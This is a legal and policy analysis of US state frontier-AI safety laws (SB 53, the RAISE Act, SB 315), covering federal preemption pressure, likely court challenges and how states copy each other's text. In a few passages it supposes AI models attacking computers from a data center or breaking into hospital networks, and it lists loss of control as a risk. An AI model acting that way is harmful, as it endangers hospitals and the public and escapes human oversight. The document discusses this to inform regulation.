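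| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | States were still waiting for full rules on the money in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposal on July 1; apparently no final version |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | No deadline until there is a list |
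| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | Published in March 2026 |

The order exempts child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, but only from its recommendation to Congress. The Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list.

The executive order doesn't exempt frontier laws from any of its provisions, and one passage seems aimed at them. It requires the Commerce Department to identify laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and reporting, and Manatt names it among the laws the task force is considering. S&P Global reports that Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy added the RAISE Act as a target in a letter, saying its reach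 made New York a "de facto national regulator".

The missing list gives these states little protection. The order's text doesn't require Commerce to refer a law before the Justice Department can sue, although Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes referral as a required step. The department joined the Colorado case when the list was already more than a month late, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that day. Baker Botts correctly notes that a state law stays in force until a judge blocks it, and a judge will do that early in a case only if the challenger meets a demanding standard.

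### Broadband money and pressure on state bills

The federal government has more influence over states through funding than through lawsuits. Its $42.45 billion internet access program will have about $22 billion left after states pay for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*. States had hoped to spend their shares of the remaining money on other things, such as helping people get online. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this money to states with listed AI laws, as far as federal law allows. He also told all agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

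The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, has been slow to say who qualifies for what. In September it assigned some of the leftover money to a new bidding round and postponed decisions about other uses (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states still didn't know how they could use all their funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

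A state that lost broadband money over an AI law would have a good case. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants, but Congress has to state them clearly, and they have to relate to the program's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws. To supply the connection, Trump's order tells Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks, but an agency's explanation can't add a condition that Congress never wrote.

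The threat can work anyway, because legislators have to vote long before a court would rule. Louisiana's legislators halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an "onerous" law. Until the agency publishes a definition, legislators who want to protect their state's funding have to avoid any bill that might qualify, including bills that a precise definition would exclude.

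The White House also opposed Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's transparency bill for frontier developers, and Utah still has no frontier law. Republicans run both Louisiana and Utah, so legislators there had political as well as financial reasons to heed the White House. Illinois faced the same financial threat, but its House passed SB 315 with no votes against. But two states are weak evidence of a partisan pattern, and Babwah Brennen found no such pattern in his counts of AI laws in general.

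### The FTC's and FCC's theories

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its proposed policy statement, which commissioners approved 2–0, argues that people expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers toward an ideological goal deceives them. By this reasoning, federal law would override a state law that required such steering, because obeying the state law would mean breaking federal law.

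A developer could usually obey both the state and the FTC with a simple disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company can avoid liability under the proposal by prominently telling users what its model aims to do. The law firm adds that the FTC might still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, but laws requiring transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with honest disclosure.

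The proposal also has weak legal authority. A policy statement isn't a regulation, and courts decide for themselves what the statute means. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

Suppose a developer's safety framework leads it to make a model refuse detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus. The refusal withholds true information, which resembles what the FTC objects to, but the developer has published the policy, so it isn't secretly steering the model's answers. In this way, SB 53 makes the kind of deception the FTC describes less likely.

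The FCC's task would affect frontier laws more directly, because a national reporting standard for AI models would overlap with SB 53. The agency would first have to show that it has authority over AI developers, but Congress gave it authority over communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC couldn't impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to impose such rules on broadband.

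### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the only state law Trump named in the order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). From June 30, 2026, it would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against "algorithmic discrimination".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 and asked a federal court to block the act before that date. According to the law firm Akerman, xAI argued that the act's definition of discrimination was contradictory and political. The definition covered treating groups differently but excluded efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said that complying would force a developer to adopt the state's position on a contested question, in violation of the First Amendment.

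The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different claim. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* observes that this seems to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

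In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The case therefore gave other states no precedent on whether the original act was constitutional. The lawsuit may not have caused the repeal, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act from the start, and Akerman thinks the state might have replaced it anyway.

Narrowing a state AI law may not prevent a federal challenge. In July the FTC suggested that federal law might override Colorado's narrower act too, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. The FTC objects that an AI company could still be liable when its customers use a product in a discriminatory way, which might lead the company to alter the product's answers.

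#### Does the Colorado case carry over to frontier laws?

Most of the legal claims don't apply to the frontier laws. No frontier law classifies people by race or sex, so the equal-protection claim would have no basis. Federal law also gives the attorney general a special right to join important equal-protection cases, but that right wouldn't extend to a challenge to SB 53. The frontier laws define catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and a casualty threshold, and this definition doesn't require a developer to take a side in a dispute about fairness.

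SB 315 also had more political support than Colorado's act, which few in the industry supported and the governor was reluctant about. SB 315's backers included OpenAI, Anthropic and an enthusiastic governor.

The timing of the Colorado lawsuit is more relevant. A company sued less than three months before an expensive duty was due to begin, and the prospect of litigation gave a hesitant legislature another reason to rewrite the law. A state whose governor is already wavering could rewrite a frontier law under similar pressure, even if its legal position is strong.

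### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A law that favors local companies over out-of-state ones almost always fails. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to argue that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

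The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, from 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of larger pens. Pork producers argued that the Constitution forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere.

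The producers also relied on an older test, which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this point too, but only 5–4, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against money, while others thought the producers hadn't shown a large enough burden. The test remains valid, so an AI developer could use it.

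A developer could also argue that AI is different from pork. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that a farmer can build separate pens for the California market, but a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. If California changed how developers train models, everyone in the country would get the changed model. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on behalf of the investment firm a16z that many state AI bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits, and that Congress's inaction doesn't authorize states to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

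That last point proves little, because states don't need Congress's permission to protect their residents' safety. The argument about training is much better, but it applies only to laws that control training. SB 53 lets a developer train its model as it likes and then describe what it did to reduce catastrophic risk, so no developer has to train two models.

A judge would also find the balancing test awkward to apply to disasters that haven't happened. Suppose a state's law costs five developers $2 million a year each and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster in that state by one in 10,000. The expected annual benefit is $10 million, equal to the total cost. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so a judge would have no good basis for calling the burden "clearly excessive". This uncertainty favors the state, because the challenger has to prove the imbalance.

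### The free speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a state tells someone what to say. Most laws fail this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Courts review commercial disclosure requirements more leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unduly burdensome. In *Zauderer*, that interest was preventing deception. Several appeals courts, including the one that covers California, also accept other interests, such as public health.

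The Supreme Court showed the limits of this exception in 2018, when it ruled against a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers to tell clients about state-sponsored services, including abortion. The law made the centers advertise something they opposed, and the required information was controversial and not about their own services.

Two 2024 decisions by the appeals court that covers California are more relevant to frontier AI laws. In one, the court objected to a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation, because the law forced them to reveal their opinions on contentious issues. In the other, the court ruled that California probably couldn't make online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. Those reports went to the state in confidence, so confidentiality alone doesn't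 make a reporting requirement constitutional.

A challenger to SB 53 would argue that a safety framework is also a report of opinions, because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and the law makes a company explain where it sets its thresholds and why. The state's best reply is that the 2024 cases concerned what people may read and say online, where government pressure can lead a company to censor its users, and that a plan for protecting model weights from theft doesn't raise that concern. Akerman expects the disclosures in SB 315 to fit within *Zauderer*, since they describe a company's own procedures, auditors' findings and past events.

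A court may rule on a related question first. In December 2025 xAI sued over another California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is easier to defend because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

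### A framework, an audit and a shutdown order

The legal risk rises as a state moves from asking what a developer does to controlling it.

| Duty | Risk under the Commerce Clause | Risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Low: one document can serve every state | Low to moderate: the developer has to explain its views on risk |
| Independent audit | Low for one state; higher if several states demand separate audits | Low to moderate: mostly facts, with some judgments by the auditor |
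| Shutdown order | High: it can cut off users in every state | Depends on the reason for the order |

Developers choose the wording of their safety frameworks and most of the commitments in them. A state could reduce the remaining First Amendment risk by asking for facts, such as which tests a company runs and what result triggers a safeguard, and not asking general questions about how dangerous AI is. The ban on misleading statements carries even less risk, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

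An audit intrudes more, because outsiders read confidential files and the developer must publish a summary of someone else's conclusions. But public companies have long had to publish auditors' opinions on their accounts, and Illinois's auditors check a company against its own written promises. An audit of whether a model's safeguards are good enough, as in the Massachusetts Senate's bill, would involve more judgment and be easier to attack as controversial.

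Cost is the other weak point of audits. One yearly audit is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but incompatible audits in five states would give a challenger much better evidence of a burden. Illinois has prepared for this by allowing its emergency management agency to accept federal rules as a substitute if they are similar enough and also require independent audits, according to Akerman. A developer that follows those rules then counts as complying with SB 315. If it breaks them, Illinois can enforce them even when the federal government won't.

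The comparison with pork helps developers most in the case of a shutdown order, which California's AB 1 would allow. California officials could shut down a model that a hospital in Ohio relies on. They could limit the order to users in California, but that would do little to stop a model attacking computers from a data center in Texas. The state's need would also be greatest in such an emergency, so a court would probably accept a short order against an attack in progress far more readily than a long one based on a prediction.

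A shutdown order raises free speech questions because it stops a model from producing text. Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue that a model's outputs are expressive speech and that state-mandated guardrails restrict the content of that speech. Courts haven't settled this. A state can avoid much of the problem by basing an order on what a model does. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, isn't protected speech, whether a person or a model does it. An order to withdraw a model because it gives people dangerous information would be harder to defend, especially if the same information is in libraries.

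Akerman also considers whether terms such as "meaningful human oversight" are too vague to be lawful. Courts are fairly tolerant of general wording in civil regulations, so this argument is unlikely to invalidate a whole frontier law. It would work better as a defense in a borderline case, such as a state seeking to penalize a developer for not reporting an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

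### Who might sue, and when

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 seems to have become public by early December 2026. Developers have had little reason to sue. Their published frameworks predate the laws, the penalties are small, and a company that sued would have to explain to customers why it didn't want to describe its safety practices.

The audit requirement is a more likely target. On the morning of the House vote, Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked Illinois legislators to reject SB 315. Its chief executive said the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". xAI has sued two states over AI laws. The Justice Department could also sue, but it would have to identify a federal interest of its own, because free speech claims normally belong to the companies.

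Akerman doesn't expect courts to engage seriously with SB 315 until mid-2027 or later, because its main duties begin in 2028. But its requirements for incident reports and ownership statements start on January 1, 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. A developer that wanted to block those requirements before they start would have to go to court this month.

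## How states copy one another's laws and what other jurisdictions can adopt

New York's legislators replaced their own bill with a close copy of California's SB 53, and Illinois's legislators then borrowed from both. Because the three laws share most of their wording, a court ruling against one would endanger the other two. A fourth state could easily copy them too, but some provisions would benefit it much less than others.

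### How New York's bill came to match California's

In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found several overlapping features in the California, New York and Michigan bills. It attributed their shift from liability toward transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

New York's bill lost its strictest provisions in two rounds. The March 2025 text, published by the New York State Legislature, has a section on employees' rights and refers to audit reports. The text the legislature passed in June has no section on employees, and its definition of permitted redactions no longer mentions audits. California hadn't yet passed SB 53, so copying can't explain these losses.

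The June bill was still much stricter than the law that replaced it. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains that the bill would have required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk. MultiState expected the industry to fight the bill as hard as it had fought SB 1047, and noted that Governor Hochul might have until New Year's Eve to decide. When she signed on December 19, SB 53 had been law for almost three months, so she had been able to offer the legislature an already enacted law as an alternative.

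| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | As rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered above a cost threshold | No special rule |
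| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Loss of control as a catastrophic risk | Not listed | Listed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of owners | None | Required |
| Dedicated state office | None | In the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Senate passed the June bill 58–1, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, and passed the milder rewrite by the same margin in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Senators were evidently willing to pass either version, so the governor decided which one became law.

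The rewrite weakened New York's law on the most important point, the release ban. But it also lowered the casualty threshold, added loss of control and created an office that can write rules. It remains stricter than California's law on incident deadlines, the detail required in safety frameworks and penalties for repeat violations.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors presented the signed act as "a new floor for AI safety". By then they had agreed to bring it close to the level California had already set. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this change a remarkably fast example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments adopt California's rules.

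New York's legislators adapted the text to their own state. The current law, as printed by the New York State Legislature, exempts academic research at New York's colleges and Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities computing power. Another state that copied the text word for word would exempt research at New York's colleges but not at its own.

### What Illinois took, including the mistakes

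Illinois's SB 315 combines the two earlier laws. Its list of framework topics and its definition of a covered employee come from California. The 72-hour deadline, the ownership statement, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the rule that developers share the state's costs come from New York. Legislators then added the yearly audit and required developers to renew their ownership statements every year, rather than every two years as in New York.

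States copy drafting errors along with good ideas. New York's law penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but it never defines that term, only "large frontier developer." Illinois's SB 315 repeats the undefined phrase.

Illinois also seems to have merged two incompatible rules on how often developers send summaries of internal risks. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires its office to agree to the schedule. SB 315 describes the schedule as "specified by the large frontier developer" and, at the end of the same sentence, "agreed upon by the Agency". A developer could argue that only later updates need the agency's agreement.

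New York made a similar mistake when it copied from California. Its law exempts the summaries on internal use from public-records requests, but the exemption cites section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's law puts that duty in its transparency section, so New York's drafters probably copied the cross-reference and then moved the duty. A judge would probably correct such an obvious error, but a journalist could still sue for the documents first. A fourth state should start from California's text, where this cross-reference works, and add other states' provisions one at a time.

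Smaller states can supply ideas too. CSIS reported in June 2026 that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted the independent verification organization model. California's governor signed a version of it three months later.

### Legislators, advocates and companies

The legislators who wrote the three laws work together openly. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes a joint letter about the Hugging Face attack that Wiener, Bores and Didech published on September 4, 2026. They asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with outside bodies to verify that companies kept to it. They said the framework would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

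Didech also hopes to influence Congress. A WIRED story reposted by ClawdBytes (2026) quotes him saying that laws like his make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something". On this view, a state benefits from copying the text even if its own law has no direct effect, because doing so adds to the pressure for a federal law.

Advocacy groups also bring bill text from one state to another. In California an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea, helped draft the bill and recruited supporters. Encode did this for SB 53. The Secure AI Project was among the groups that publicly argued for Illinois's audits. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to AnIntent. Such groups are useful to a legislature without AI specialists because they provide a draft and know how it fared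 elsewhere. They also have their own priorities, so legislators should ask which provisions other states rejected and why.

Companies also propose drafts. While the 2025 bills were under debate, Anthropic published a transparency framework meant for legislators at any level of government. CSIS was surprised that it omitted measures to protect model weights. All three state laws require developers to address weight protection, so legislators didn't simply copy Anthropic's framework.

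Illinois is the clearest case of companies competing to shape a state law. In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from liability for mass-casualty events, PPC Land reported. Fortune (2026) compared it with SB 3261, an Anthropic-backed bill that would have made developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak. Less than two months later, the legislature passed SB 315 with both companies' support.

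### "Reverse federalism" and its critics

OpenAI calls this process, in which a national rule starts in the states, reverse federalism. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), describes states passing laws that "mirror one another" until they form a de facto national standard. Congress could then write that standard into federal law.

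Lehane says every state law should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that further additions would cause "policy creep". He leaves out whistleblower protection, although he lists it as a requirement for a federal law. He also wants states to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

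OpenAI changed its method more than its goal, which is still a single national standard. In March 2025, when more than 781 AI bills were pending, the company asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's president was still helping to fund a super PAC that seeks to preempt state laws while Lehane praised those laws.

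The main criticism is that laws converge on whatever the industry will accept. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* argues that AI companies "are now dictating their own rules". CSIS is more restrained, but it also describes the most widely accepted measures as the minimum that all interested parties could agree on.

That minimum may be low. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its best performer 34%. If state laws mainly require what companies already do, they give legal backing to practices that these groups consider inadequate. Both groups want stronger safety measures and may grade harshly,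 and the 2025 grades are now old, but 34% is low enough that even a much more lenient grader would be unlikely to rate the best performer highly.

Illinois is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. OpenAI started the session supporting a bill that limited its liability, but by the end it had endorsed compulsory audits. The industry's objections have swayed governors more than legislators. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul insisted on rewriting a bill that both houses had passed by wide margins. A state whose governor would sign a stricter law has less reason to settle for the common text.

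Another objection is that the strategy protects large companies from competition. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls it a "regulatory moat", but also reports that OpenAI wants national rules to exempt start-ups and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Rules that exempt smaller competitors would do little to protect large companies from them. A state worried about this can check whether the draft still includes the revenue threshold.

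### Clauses that make the laws fit together

A developer can assess "catastrophic risk" once and publish one safety framework for all three states, mainly because they define the term identically. Crowell & Moring advises companies to run a single compliance program for all three. A state that lowered the casualty threshold from 50 to 40 would gain almost no safety, but every developer's lawyers would have to check whether the old assessment still applied.

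California's and Illinois's laws both limit local rules, which prevents the same problem inside a state. New York's March 2025 bill had a section titled "Preemption", but the current law has no such section, so New York City might be able to add its own requirements. Copying the two sentences that limit local rules in Illinois's law would settle the question.

The states also prepared for federal rules by including equivalence clauses, which let a developer satisfy a state duty by following a federal one. These clauses matter only if Congress does not preempt the state laws. The table compares California's clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces, with those in New York and Illinois.

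| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to accept equivalent federal rules? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| What the federal rules must require | Incident reporting at least about as strict as the state's | Same | Same, plus independent audits |
| Which state duties they can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the act that the federal rules cover |
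| Copy of the report for the state | Not required | Required, at the same time | Not required |

California's clause has the useful side effect of making federal guidance legally binding on developers that opt in. The federal rule can be a guidance document, which normally binds nobody, but a developer that opts in and then fails to follow it violates SB 53.

The drawback is that California could stop receiving reports. A developer would send them to the federal government, and California's Office of Emergency Services would learn of an incident only if federal officials told it. New York avoids this by requiring a copy, so its version is the better one to adopt.

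None of the three clauses accepts a report made to another state, so a developer with one serious incident will have to notify California, New York and two agencies in Illinois. Notifying four recipients is a nuisance, but notifying 50 would be a burden during an emergency. A new law should count a report filed in any of these states as sufficient, provided the developer sends a copy.

A rival Illinois bill would have extended this idea to foreign rules. A developer with a suitable safety framework could have met one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security rules. This is convenient for companies, but a state that accepts foreign rules should accept only the version it has reviewed, because it has no say in later amendments.

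### What a government outside the United States would recognize

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, covers many of the same subjects as the state laws. The Code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have a reason to sign, because following it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the binding but broadly worded duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

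| | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required of large frontier developers | Required of signatories before they put a model on the market |
| Risk thresholds | Developer chooses them | Developer sets tiers, with at least one that no current model has reached |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
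| Outside evaluation | Optional in California and New York; Illinois audits compliance | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days or 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the Code, developers can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. They will be tempted to overuse both exceptions. Even so, the Code calls for outsiders to examine the model, which is a more demanding check than comparing a company's records with its promises.

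The Code also asks developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest current risk tier. An American state could add this estimate to its list of framework topics with very little effort. Officials would then have some warning before a developer built a model such as one that could run a large cyberattack unaided, though companies have often been wrong about how soon their models would improve.

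The Code would probably have required the Hugging Face attack to be reported within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. It also provides that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. California's reporting section doesn't include this assurance, and adding it would remove a reason for lawyers to advise against reporting.

CSIS attributes the similarity to people and organizations that worked on both sides of the Atlantic, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53.

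Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese rules that already require providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. No American state requires this, but the Chinese assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators add compulsory safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk, which American states already have.

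A country copying an American text would need to change its substance as well as the names of agencies. In New York and Illinois, only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations can be developers, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would probably fall outside the law. Countries without America's limits on compelled speech and on state power over national commerce could also set safety standards directly, rather than only requiring companies to publish their own.

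### A state of five million people

Suppose a state has five million residents, about 1.5% of the American population, with no frontier developer and nobody in its government who has worked on frontier models. A developer with $10 billion in American revenue would earn roughly $150 million there if sales followed population. That is enough to make the developer send the state copies of incident reports it already files elsewhere. But if the state demanded changes to a new model, the developer could delay the release there and go ahead everywhere else.

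| Part of the law | What the state gains by copying it | Staff and expertise | Can it rely on other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and definitions | Developers can reuse their existing work | A legislative drafter | Yes, by using the same text |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | No new information, but its attorney general can enforce them | A lawyer, with outside experts for a lawsuit | Yes, the documents are public |
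| Independent audits | A backup if Illinois repeals its law | Almost none if it accepts Illinois's audits | Yes, Illinois requires a public summary and redacted report |
| Incident reports | Warnings for its hospitals and utilities | One or two officials, a secure system and someone on call | Not on California's; perhaps on New York's |
| Summaries on internal use | Very little | Specialists in frontier models | Better left to larger states |
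| Whistleblower protection | Cover for remote staff and contractors | Courts and labor officials have the skills | No |
| Penalties | The power to sue without waiting for California | Experienced litigators | No, it needs its own law |
| Regulatory sandbox | Useful only if its own rules block a product | Licensing officials and experts in each field | No, but it can copy Utah's published agreements |

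Publication duties would add the least in an adopting state, even though they seem central to these laws, because the state's officials can already read every framework that California requires. Enacting the same duty would still be a useful safeguard. The state could sue a developer that broke its published commitments, and the duty would remain if California repealed its law or a new attorney general there lost interest in enforcing it.

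Incident reports are confidential, and California's SB 53 doesn't list other states as permitted recipients. New York may send its reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state. The receiving state would first need to exempt the reports from its own public-records law, because New York's exemption doesn't bind officials elsewhere. If it didn't, New York would have good reason to refuse.

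The state shouldn't depend on New York's goodwill, though. It could require any developer that files an incident report in California, New York or Illinois to send it a copy at the same time, which wouldn't require the developer to write anything new. If a model had been breaking into a common type of hospital software, the state could warn its hospitals the day the report was filed. The state still wouldn't learn of incidents that fall outside the other states' definitions of a reportable incident.

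Whistleblower protection is also worth adopting, because California's law doesn't cover workers in other states. In a state with no frontier developer, few people would use a law written only for frontier safety staff. A general law like New York's would protect those staff along with nurses and factory workers, and wouldn't require anyone in government to understand AI.

Such a law would be cheap to administer. Three officials at $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, or 12 cents per resident. The state could instead charge developers, as New York and Illinois do. Six companies paying equal shares would owe $100,000 each. Both states call for "pro rata" shares without saying whether these are equal or based on revenue, so the new law should specify which.

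### Identical text, stricter text or no law

The case for identical text is strongest for definitions, deadlines and document formats, where a difference takes up developers' time without making anyone safer. Common wording would also help attorneys general bring joint cases, as they did against tobacco companies, and share the cost of experts. A court's reading of one statute would be useful evidence of what the others mean.

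But identical text copies the gaps too, such as the lack of any duty to report stolen model weights before someone is hurt.

Copies also go out of date. If California enacts AB 1 and lowers its computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a state that copied SB 53 in 2026 will still use 10^26. Legislators could adopt California's law "as amended from time to time", but many state constitutions restrict handing future lawmaking to another legislature. Safer options are to let a state agency update the thresholds within limits and to require legislators to review the law every two years.

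A state can reasonably go further where a stricter rule adds little burden for developers and fills a known gap. A small state could require reports of stolen weights and of models that break into outside systems, even when nobody is hurt. Developers would have to investigate such events anyway. If the rule produced useful warnings, larger states could copy it, just as other states can now work from the text of Illinois's audit requirement. A small state is poorly equipped to assign its own evaluators or order shutdowns. Lehane's objection to states conducting technical reviews is persuasive for a state with three AI officials, but much less so for California, which could hire specialists.

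One argument against a state passing its own law is that it already benefits from California's rules without one. Its legislators also have limited time, and the federal government could override the law or threaten the state's broadband funding. A long statute might also give residents false confidence if the state didn't hire the staff to carry it out.

Those are good reasons to avoid a long statute, but weaker reasons to avoid a law of a few pages that requires copies of incident reports, protects workers who report serious dangers and lets the attorney general enforce developers' published promises. If every other state relied on California, New York and Illinois, three attorneys general would be responsible for enforcing the safety promises of companies whose models people use in all 50 states.
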